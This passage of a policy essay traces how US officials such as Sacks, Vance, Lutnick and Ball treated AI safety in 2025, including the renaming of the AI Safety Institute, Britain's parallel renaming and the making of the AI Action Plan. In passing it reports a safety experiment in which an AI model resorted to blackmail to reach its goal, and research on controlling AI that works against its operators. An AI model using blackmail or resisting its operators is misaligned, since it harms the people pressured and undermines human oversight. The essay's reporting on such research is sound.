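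Sacks said he was defending "permissionless innovation", the freedom of two people in a garage to build something without first asking Washington. The phrase has its background in policy advocacy rather than science. Adam Thierer, now of the R Street Institute, made it the title of a 2014 book about technology policy, and R Street used it to praise Vance's speech the day he gave it.

### Effective altruists, censors and the left

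In early November, Sacks widened the attack to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He was targeting effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to work out how to do the most good with their money. Some of its members prioritize preventing existential catastrophes. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks claimed the movement's billionaires had paid for Americans' distrust of AI.

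This time he cited a researcher, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology. She had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, among them Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been convicted of fraud. She put the total at more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Weiss-Blatt isn't an AI scientist, and her work is evidence about who funds the warnings, not whether they are true. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

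To show that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI did more good than harm. The same figures appear in the 2025 AI Index from Stanford HAI, the institute Li co-directs. They are weak evidence for his conclusion, because Canadians and the Dutch were about as doubtful as Americans in the same survey, with 40% and 36% agreeing. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about.

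Sacks already held this view before the summer. When Barack Obama shared a warning about AI and jobs that spring, Sacks called it part of an "influence operation" run by effective altruist billionaires pursuing "Global AI Governance". By then he was calling the network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

On the a16z podcast he tied all of this to party politics. He said the left needed a "central organizing catastrophe" to justify controlling the economy and information, and that AI was replacing climate change in that role. He worried most about AI that lies to people on behalf of whoever is in power. He said of this danger, "It was not described by James Cameron. It was described by George Orwell." He thought state laws against algorithmic discrimination would push developers toward building such AI, because they would have to distort true answers that might disadvantage a protected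 group.

He also gave an inaccurate history of the effective altruists. He said that after Bankman-Fried's arrest they needed a new cause to replace pandemics and settled on existential risk from AI. But Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority years before FTX collapsed in 2022, and it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. a16z's own head of government affairs, Collin McCune, was much closer to the truth when he complained that the effective altruists had a ten-year head start.

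### Which claims did more of the work

| Occasion (2025) | Claim about the technology | Political claim | Source credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February | None about loss of control | Safety rules protect incumbents; AI must be free of bias and censorship | None |
| Sacks's post, August | No model is running away from the rest or setting its own goals | Competition prevents "Orwellian" control | Srinivasan |
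| Sacks on Anthropic, October | None | Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulators | None |
| Sacks on the a16z podcast, November | Superintelligence is not imminent | The left and effective altruists want control of AI | Karpathy, Srinivasan |
| Sacks's post on donors, November | "Godlike" AI is propaganda | Billionaires paid for public distrust | Weiss-Blatt |

The rhetoric relied more on political claims than on technical ones. Only the August post depends mainly on an argument about what AI can do. Vance's speech and the attack on Anthropic would read almost the same without their technical claims.

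Some evidence even suggests that Sacks didn't fully accept the skeptics' conclusion. In the spring he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast attacked Anthropic and the effective altruists at length. Mowshowitz, who was furious about the episode, gave them credit for agreeing several times that existential risk from AI is real, which LeCun would not have conceded. But Mowshowitz also noticed that by "existential" they often seemed to mean the effect on jobs, so it isn't clear how much they conceded.

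On the a16z podcast, Sacks dismissed safety research as having a "patina of pseudoscience", citing an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. He called such studies contrived. This one was, since Anthropic's researchers invented the company and left the model few other ways to achieve its goal. But researchers contrive these scenarios for the same reason engineers stage crash tests, to learn how a system can fail before it does so in ordinary use.

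### How a16z tells the story

In the September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, McCune and Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, gave the firm's history of the debate. McCune traced the trouble to Senate hearings in 2023, where chief executives asked for regulation and "spooked Capitol Hill" with talk of the end of the world. By his account, effective altruists had already spent a decade influencing think tanks and nonprofits, Biden's order and a rush of state bills followed the hearings, and a16z was "playing catch up".

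McCune also recalled a meeting in which Biden officials said that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI and that the government would have to keep them under tight control. Andreessen has often told this story, and on the podcast with Sacks he added that the officials planned to ban open-source AI. In July 2024, the Biden administration published advice to leave open-weight models unrestricted for the time being, though officials may well have said something alarming in the meeting.

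McCune focused on executives, donors and officials, whereas Ng's thank-you letter after the veto of SB 1047 included LeCun and Li alongside the investors. Lobbyists like to claim victories, so McCune's emphasis is only weak evidence that the scientists were unimportant. He also had a reason to make the other side look rich. He said the effective altruists' money "dwarfed" the industry's, while Mowshowitz maintained that a16z and Meta far outspent everyone who was worried about AI. They may be counting different things, since much of the donors' billion went to research and the industry's money to lobbying.

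The firm did borrow one idea from skeptical scientists. Perault praised an article by Martin Casado on "marginal risk", the danger an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Kapoor, Narayanan, Bommasani and their colleagues had developed this as a test for open-weight models in a 2024 paper, and federal officials relied on it in their July 2024 advice. It's a useful test, and a model that adds a lot of danger fails it. Neither Vance in Paris nor Sacks in his posts about doomers used it.

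In December 2024 Casado published an article in Fortune, calling in its headline for AI policy based on "evidence, not existential angst" (*a16z partner Martin Casado*, 2024). That same week he told a conference that he hoped academics and technologists would now advise policymakers. Brice reported that he shared the stage with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a proposal for evidence-based AI policy that Li had also signed. Song wanted more transparency from developers and better monitoring of AI systems after release. The officials who took over a month later shared Casado's impatience with angst, but in Paris Vance didn't ask for more transparency or better monitoring.

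### Did the skeptics make it acceptable?

Politicians who want to ignore a warning don't need to know it's false if experts disagree about it, so scientists can help them without being quoted. In May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, an official who laughed at them would have looked ignorant. Over the next two years, LeCun repeatedly called the fear preposterous, and journalists writing about AI risk regularly quoted him as the other side. By 2025 Sacks could laugh at the warning every few weeks without looking ignorant.

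LeCun had also set the tone. In October 2023 he named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the people lobbying hardest, and told the physicist Max Tegmark that his "fear-mongering campaigns" would leave a few companies in control of AI. Two years later Sacks also used the word "fear-mongering" against Amodei's company. It is much easier for a White House adviser to talk this way when a Turing Award winner has already done so about his own colleagues.

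This is easy to overrate, however, because "fear-mongering" is a common word and Andreessen's circle had its own invective. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy, next to "sustainability" and "trust and safety", a grouping much like the one Sacks later promoted. Pérez-Urbina analyzed 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025 and found that their views became markedly more polarized after the release of ChatGPT. The public had also used chatbots for more than two years without a catastrophe. Sacks thought the case for strict control "really started to fall apart" when DeepSeek arrived, because supporters of strict control had assumed that China was far behind.

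In the November interview, Sacks complained that even Republican politicians were falling for the doomer story. So even if LeCun and Ng had made disbelief the respectable position in Washington, it hadn't yet persuaded everyone in the president's own party.

LeCun made his clearest contribution to the fight with Anthropic after Sacks had started it. In mid-November 2025 the company reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to carry out a largely automated cyberattack, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called urgently for regulation. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun told him on X, adding that they were scaring everyone with dubious studies. His reply put a Turing Award winner behind an accusation Sacks had made a month earlier.

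## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

While Vance and Sacks were publicly attacking AI safety, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025, but left most of its work unchanged. Nine months earlier, a House committee had voted to drop "safety" from the institute's name, and its leaders had already complained about the quality of AI safety research. Scientific criticism may therefore have contributed indirectly to the renaming, although the critics in Congress had wanted to strengthen the institute.

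### A small office without a law behind it

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, which announced it in November 2023. Its first jobs, according to MeriTalk, included researching how to measure AI safety, testing AI models, and writing guidelines on authenticating content and detecting synthetic material. It could not block a model's release or fine anyone.

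Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements covering testing before release. In October 2024 Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers, as the Center for AI Policy's *It’s Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* noted. His officials also negotiated an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI but never announced it. A former Biden adviser mentioned the agreement on a podcast in March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

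Congress gave the institute $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that Britain had committed £100 million to its own institute. Congress never passed a law establishing the American institute, so a commerce secretary could change its name and duties without a vote.

### The House Science Committee's complaint

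On December 14, 2023, when the institute was a few weeks old, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans. They were the chairman, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican; the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren; and four subcommittee leaders, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Haley Stevens. According to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they warned that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

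The immediate cause was NIST's plan to give research grants to two outside groups without an apparent competition. NIST officials had told committee staff about the plan six weeks earlier, but did not mention it at a public meeting in November or at a briefing for congressional staff in December. One of the groups was the RAND Corporation, according to two people the reporter did not name. RAND had accepted more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, and RAND's senior staff had helped with Biden's AI order. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

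The news report does not name any scientist who advised the signers. In a footnote, the signers cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not been peer reviewed. A policy specialist at a technology company told the reporter that the committee cared about "measurement science" and that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, welcomed the letter and complained of "AI governance hype", but she made these comments after the letter was written. Skeptical researchers may well have influenced the letter through the committee's staff, on whom Lofgren relied heavily. If LeCun was one of those researchers, he didn't share the complaint about RAND, whose work on biological weapons he cited a month later.

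The signers supported research on AI safety and wanted it to be better. In February 2024, Stevens and Obernolte led a request for an additional $10 million for the institute, and Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They would have been unlikely to request this money if they had thought the whole subject was science fiction.

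The next month, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were outraged by a plan to appoint Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists answered that Biden had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". The Commerce Department appointed him anyway. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the VentureBeat story controversial and noted that it relied on two anonymous sources, so the story is weak evidence of what NIST's scientists thought.

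### How "safety" first left the name

In September 2024 Obernolte proposed a law that would have made the institute permanent and renamed it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote, two months before the presidential election.

Lofgren supported the bill but was the member who objected to dropping "safety" from the institute's name. She said the institute's mission would not change and that a new name would cause needless confusion at home and abroad. In the transcript published in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), she also repeated her view that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and said that nobody could yet properly measure the "marginal risks" of AI systems, the idea that Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani had championed. She evidently saw no conflict between skeptical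 research and the word "safety".

Obernolte didn't explain the name at that meeting. He emphasized that the center's standards would be voluntary and based on consensus. "Reliability" is easier to measure than "safety", so the complaints of 2023 may have influenced his choice, but he also had an obvious political reason, since he wanted other Republicans to vote for an institute created under Biden. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence among the bill's supporters, so the name evidently didn't stop them from backing it.

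Obernolte, one of the Republicans who had signed the critical letter, tried to save the institute. In early February 2025, with Trump back in office and the institute's future in doubt, he told a House hearing that he would try again to write it into law (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

### The companies that wanted to keep it

Several of the largest technology companies publicly supported the institute. On October 21, 2024, ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, asked the leaders of Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year. More than 60 companies, universities and other organizations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. LeCun's employer, Meta, also signed, as did the political arm of the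 Center for AI Safety and SV Angel, the investment firm founded by Ron Conway, who had opposed SB 1047.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047 that summer, but they had good commercial reasons to support the institute. It could vouch for their models and write technical standards that customers would trust, and it had no power to punish them. Their support counts against the idea that industry pressure brought the institute down, though it doesn't show that they were eager for strict oversight. a16z did not sign, but neither did most investment firms, so this is only slight evidence that it wanted the institute gone.

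Few, if any, prominent people appear to have openly campaigned to close the institute. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, may have come closest. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reports that in July 2024 he filed an amendment to strike and replace the Senate bill that would have authorized the institute. But the committee approved the bill, and three other Republicans, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, were among its leaders, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

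Cruz got several changes into the bill. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described one that would have required the president to forbid federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems be "designed in an equitable way". It targeted rules on discrimination, which have little to do with whether AI could kill everyone. Congress adjourned without passing either the House or the Senate bill.

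Some conservatives had come to dislike the term "AI safety". Kara Frederick, who had led technology policy at the Heritage Foundation and later became a special assistant to Trump, said in 2024 that it was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Ritchie and colleagues also quote her as saying that she didn't think "the Wild West" had worked out in other areas of technology. Someone with both opinions would want to keep a testing institute open but rename it.

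### Cuts that didn't come

The institute nearly disappeared because it was so new that nearly all its staff were on probation, a reason unrelated to AI. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easy to dismiss. After reports in February that the administration planned to include the institute's staff in its mass firings, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

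Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) left open whether officials were singling out the institute or just choosing the easiest people to fire. The reports came a week after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, to which the institute's staff had not been invited, so the threatened cuts looked like part of a campaign against AI safety. But the planned cuts at NIST would also have hit more than half of the staff running a program to bring chip manufacturing to the United States, and nobody had accused them of alarmism about AI.

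The mass firing did not happen. In March, Axios credited pushback in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball called the plan "an existential threat" to the institute, but noted that the administration had since clarified that it was not ordering agencies to fire such employees. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, but the institute kept testing models. That month, Anthropic said the institute had examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release.

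### New instructions for researchers

In early March, NIST sent a revised agreement to the institute's consortium, the outside organizations that collaborate with it. The old version asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST removed all three terms and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired report. The new wording closely follows Trump's Executive Order 14179, which had made human flourishing and economic competitiveness goals of federal policy.

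These deletions make it unlikely that NIST was following Ng's advice. NIST deleted even "responsible AI", the term he preferred. It also removed work on tracing where content comes from and labeling synthetic content, although deepfakes had been one of Li's concerns. An official guided by the skeptical scientists would have kept much of what NIST removed.

The instructions changed the vocabulary and also identified problems that the government no longer wanted researchers to help with. They covered bias at greater length than catastrophe, and concern about "woke AI" explains them better than any argument about extinction does.

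### What Lutnick changed in June

On May 29, five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a different name, citing two people familiar with the matter. An early draft of the press release reportedly gave the office largely the same responsibilities, including international work. If the sources were right, Commerce officials were prepared to keep "safety" in the name until shortly before the announcement. Somebody may have objected to the word in the final week, or the sources may have seen an old draft. Either way, officials had at some point considered the word compatible with Trump's policy, three months after Vance's speech.

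| | Before June 3, 2025 | After June 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Main purpose | Develop the science of AI safety and test models | Support American innovation and test models for threats to national security |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had signed | Voluntary |
| Staff | Small and mostly new; the threatened mass firing did not happen | Lutnick announced no cuts |
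| Risks covered | Safety, security and trustworthiness, including weapons and synthetic content | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"; flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| International role | Build a network of AI safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and make American standards dominant |

Lutnick said in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The remark was odd because the office had never censored or regulated anyone, and it makes more sense as a continuation of Trump's complaint in Iowa. Lutnick then said the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards", which made national security the center's main job just after he had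 called it a pretext.

Lutnick did not mention peer review, secretive research groups or grants to RAND. If officials had used the House letter to justify the change, they could easily have repeated those complaints, which were more accurate than the charge of censorship. The word "demonstrable" resembles what the House members and many skeptical scientists had been asking for. But Lutnick's examples included biological weapons, and the House members had cited a report on AI and biological weapons as unreliable. Lutnick took the danger more seriously than they did, or at least was content to let his staff do so.

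FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the core mission was continuing under a new name. His group had helped organize the industry letter, so it had reason to present the outcome as a success. However, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities".

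FedScoop is more accurate about the testing, which continued on the same voluntary terms. The center's role as industry's main contact in government also came from Biden's 2024 memo, although Lutnick presented it as part of the reform. Carvão and colleagues are right about some of the office's other work. It had helped found an international network of safety institutes, but now it had to guard American companies against foreign rules and assess Chinese and other foreign systems for back doors. These new jobs fit the fear of losing to China much better than they fit LeCun's or Ng's case against catastrophic risk.

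The center remained part of the government after that. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House gave it more evaluations to run, and in June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write it into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Britain dropped the word first

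On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's Paris speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

Vance could have used the same line, but Kyle went on to cite an international report led by Bengio and warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". A minister could evidently mock doomsayers and drop the word "safety"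 while taking their main fear seriously, so Lutnick's choice of name is weak evidence of what he thought about catastrophic risk.

There is good reason to suspect that Kyle was trying to please Washington. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Kyle stressed that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, two preoccupations of Trump's officials. Vance attacked European governments over free speech at the same Munich conference that day. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the new name "perhaps" reflected a desire to align British messaging with that of allies in Washington.

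Kyle (2025) gave a domestic reason for the new name in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, writing that it matched what the public expected of such an institute and that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He can't have arranged all this in the three days after Vance's speech, although British officials had known since November that Trump was coming back. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), saw the change as a sign that the British government was turning toward military uses of AI.

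Britain may have renamed its institute to align with Washington, or both governments may have acted for the same reason. Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap. Officials in both countries wanted to separate tests for weapons and cyberattacks from arguments about bias and speech, and putting "security" in the British name and "standards" in the American one was a convenient way to do it. British ministers also had to stay on good terms with a US president who cared about those arguments. Neither motive required anyone to believe LeCun or Ng, and the scientist Kyle cited was Bengio.

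The two governments differed on loss of control, which Kyle included among the risks his institute would study and Lutnick left out of his examples. That omission is the part of the American renaming that best fits the skeptical scientists' views, but Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as" and never said that the center should ignore anything else.

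## The AI Action Plan and the race with China

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the White House published its AI Action Plan, 28 pages with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the text, left the government the following month and described the work in several long interviews, so it is unusually clear whose advice counted. Ball traced much of the plan to research he had done before he joined the White House. Officials said the plan's purpose was to win a race with China, but in July they also agreed to let Nvidia sell AI chips there.

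### Who held the pen

The idea of a plan goes back to Trump's transition. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a public interview, Kratsios recalled a debate about whether to replace Biden's order with another AI strategy. Trump's team decided it wanted a list of actions. In his order of January 23, Trump gave the job of writing the plan to Kratsios, David Sacks and the national security adviser.

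OSTP took the lead within days. It has little money and can't give orders to other agencies, but Ball explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the assignment still gave it power. When agencies make conflicting demands in their comments on a draft, whoever "holds the pen" decides between them, and Ball had that role for most of the process.

Ball spent only four months at the White House. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast episode recorded on his last day, he said the plan's first draft was complete by the end of April or early May and estimated that it was about 75% similar to the published version. He told Statecraft that anyone going into the White House needs "ideas fully baked", because there is hardly any time to develop them there.

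Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which turned one big negotiation into between 20 and 40 small ones. Other White House offices read the whole draft about a month before publication, and the agencies saw the full text only at the end. Ball wanted to avoid leaks and to stop career officials from commenting on subjects outside their field. He also had AI models play the agencies so he could prepare for their objections.

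This left little room to change the general strategy late. A government biologist who thought the draft exaggerated the danger of AI-designed pathogens could have disputed a few bullet points. But to affect the strategy, a skeptical scientist would have had to reach Ball or his superiors by the spring, or to have influenced what Ball read and wrote in 2024.

Ball had worked at think tanks for about ten years before he started a newsletter on AI in January 2024. He soon became known as an early critic of SB 1047. According to *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host admires him, his criticism led advocates of open-source AI to take an interest in the bill, and he became less critical as legislators amended it. Like Li, Ng and LeCun, he opposed the California bill, but he attacked it months before Li did, so he may have influenced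 the scientists' campaign more than it influenced him. After the 2024 election, he wrote an article on what the new administration should do about AI, which led to conversations with Kratsios and eventually to the job.

Ball gave a political reason for entering the field. In *Scaling Laws*, he said his impression was that under Biden, people worried about catastrophe had been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to build a political agenda into AI systems. That complaint is about the safety advocates' allies, and it is compatible with taking catastrophic risk seriously, as Ball apparently does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still had concerns about the future, and he has predicted that the Republican Party may be the better home for people who work on AI safety.

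### The people above him

Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal before founding an investment firm, and in 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his position "techno-realism", placing it between Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for speed and outright resistance. He said of technology that "trying to stop it is like ordering the tides to stop."

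Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had the closest tie to an interested firm. He was a general partner at a16z until November 2024, and Trump announced his appointment the next month. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, says that Sacks recruited him and that he helped draft the plan. He stayed in the job until June 2026.

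*Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing the plan and didn't mention Ball. Perhaps Ball wrote the text and the other two set its direction. Ball's account is much more detailed, and although he has the usual temptation to overstate his own role, he said he wasn't the sole author. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed the introduction. Rubio had had a chance to hear LeCun's case in the Senate, but according to Ball, Rubio's main contribution was reorganizing the National Security Council in May, which moved more AI work to OSTP.

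Lynne Parker, a computer scientist and Kratsios's deputy, was the scientist closest to the drafting. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes her calling the request for public comments the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance". Parker had earlier co-chaired the federal task force on a national AI research resource, on which Li served. Their work on the task force is the best-documented connection between a leading skeptic and the office that wrote the plan, and the plan does support the research resource, which gives academics access to computing power. But the resource's pilot had begun under Biden, many organizations were asking for its expansion, and computing time for universities has no bearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

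The White House presented the plan at an event that Sacks's podcast co-hosted. The event would have been a good opportunity for officials to have a famous scientist vouch for their policy, but the speakers Goldman named were officials, investors and executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su.

### What 10,000 comments asked for

The government received 10,068 public comments. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a think tank that favors faster innovation, found that about 93% came from individuals and that about 95% of those concerned copyright. Many of these comments were from people worried about artists, but the word "copyright" doesn't appear in the plan.

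IFP focused on 721 submissions from organizations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations. Infrastructure was among the largest topics, with 1,129 recommendations. Another 605 dealt with gathering evidence about AI's risks, for instance through standard tests and incident reports, a topic the companies building the most advanced models tended to avoid. Only 156 concerned open-source AI, so the number of requests alone doesn't explain the prominence of open models in the plan.

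In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to classify the whole collection of comments by outlook. They gave each comment two labels from a list of six, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". In a trial, two language models agreed on the institution type for about 99% of comments and on the outlook for about 85%. The researchers used the cheaper model for the full set, discarded 485 comments without usable policy advice, and read 45 submissions closely themselves. They found that leading AI developers, internet platforms and venture capital firms leaned accelerationist, and that hardly anyone in the industry except Anthropic advocated safety.

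Their method couldn't identify the skeptical scientists, however, because none of the six labels was for people who doubt catastrophic risk. A comment from LeCun would probably have been labeled "open AI innovator", along with comments from people who fear extinction but also like open software.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the finished plan with comments from 755 organizations. The table combines findings from IAPP and IFP with the main requests in the best-known submissions.

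| Subject | What commenters wanted | What the White House did in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Meta and a16z wanted them free of restrictions; scholars at Li's Stanford institute also favored them | Encouraged them and left decisions about release to developers |
| Testing of models | Anthropic wanted the government to test for national security risks | Gave CAISI more testing to do, with no duty on companies to take part |
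| State AI laws | OpenAI and a16z wanted federal law to override many of them | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Meta wanted freedom to train on protected works; most individuals objected | Nothing, though Trump sided with the developers in his speech |
| Chip export controls | Most recommendations on the subject favored stronger or more effective controls | Promised better enforcement without specifying which chips to restrict |
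| High-risk uses of AI | Many organizations wanted some guardrails | No new rules |
| Ideological bias in AI | Few organizations made it a priority | Made it a priority, with a separate order on federal purchases |

AI companies got much of what they wanted from the plan. The day before publication, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute predicted that it would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". Anthropic, which Sacks would accuse of fear-mongering that October, had asked for federal testing, stronger chip controls and more electricity for data centers, and the plan contains some version of each. But the plan's attention to ideological bias came from the administration itself, not from industry lobbying.

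According to IFP, academics asked mostly for basic research and infrastructure. The White House officially supported both while trying to cut the budgets of the agencies that would pay for them.

Ball said he had looked at many of the comments and met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. When Statecraft asked which comments had been useful, he mentioned specific proposals for powering data centers and comments from dairy farmers, whose view of AI he had never considered. He had wanted the plan to include a section on agriculture but had too few ideas he was sure of. His answer didn't mention any arguments about extinction.

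Two of the skeptical scientists' arguments appear in the policy. In the passage on red tape, the drafters quoted Vance's remark in Paris about incumbents, so the plan's source for the regulatory capture argument is a politician. Kratsios, explaining the plan a week later, wanted each industry's existing regulator to handle AI in its field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical diagnostics. That is close to Ng's position on regulating applications, but Kratsios didn't need Ng to persuade him. He had been a senior White House official in 2020, when the first Trump administration issued guidance on regulating "artificial intelligence applications", three years before Ng criticized Biden's order.

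The scientists are more likely to have influenced the plan's support for open-weight models. LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that open models would keep America ahead, and the drafters made a similar case, adding that academic research depends on them. But Krishnan came from a16z, Ball already favored open-source AI, and Meta was pressing for it. The plan would very likely have supported open models without LeCun, though he had helped make them sound like a scientific necessity as well as a business interest. Ng praised this part of the plan a week after it was published.

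### Safety research under other names

The plan includes a surprising amount of the work that safety researchers had been asking for. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, it proposes a program on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Robustness means working reliably in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Safety researchers usually use "control" to mean preventing an AI system from causing damage even if it is working against its operators.

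LeCun thinks the need for such protection is remote, so an administration that had adopted his view of AI would have had little reason to propose research on it. The White House justified the research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use where national security is at stake. Someone can accept this practical reason without believing that AI might escape human control, but anyone who does believe it would want much the same research.

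On biological weapons, the drafters kept a policy that Biden had begun. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that screens its orders can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus. The plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to use suppliers that screen both the genetic sequences and the customers. Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted governments to control dangerous materials instead of AI models, so both skeptics and safety advocates could support this measure.

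The law firm Steptoe noted that the plan calls for officials to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and that the administration appeared concerned about a range of AI safety issues, though it didn't use the phrase "AI safety". Americans for Responsible Innovation saw many of the plan's provisions as part of a bipartisan consensus.

Kratsios's explanation shows how officials could keep testing AI for severe risks while distancing themselves from the concern about existential risk. He told CSIS that Biden's officials had been "manically obsessed with existential risk", and he complained that talk of "hypothetical risks" had dominated Washington. He then called testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks "critically important" and said the government should supply the experts for it. He objected that these risks had become the main purpose of AI policy, but he did not argue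 that they were unreal.

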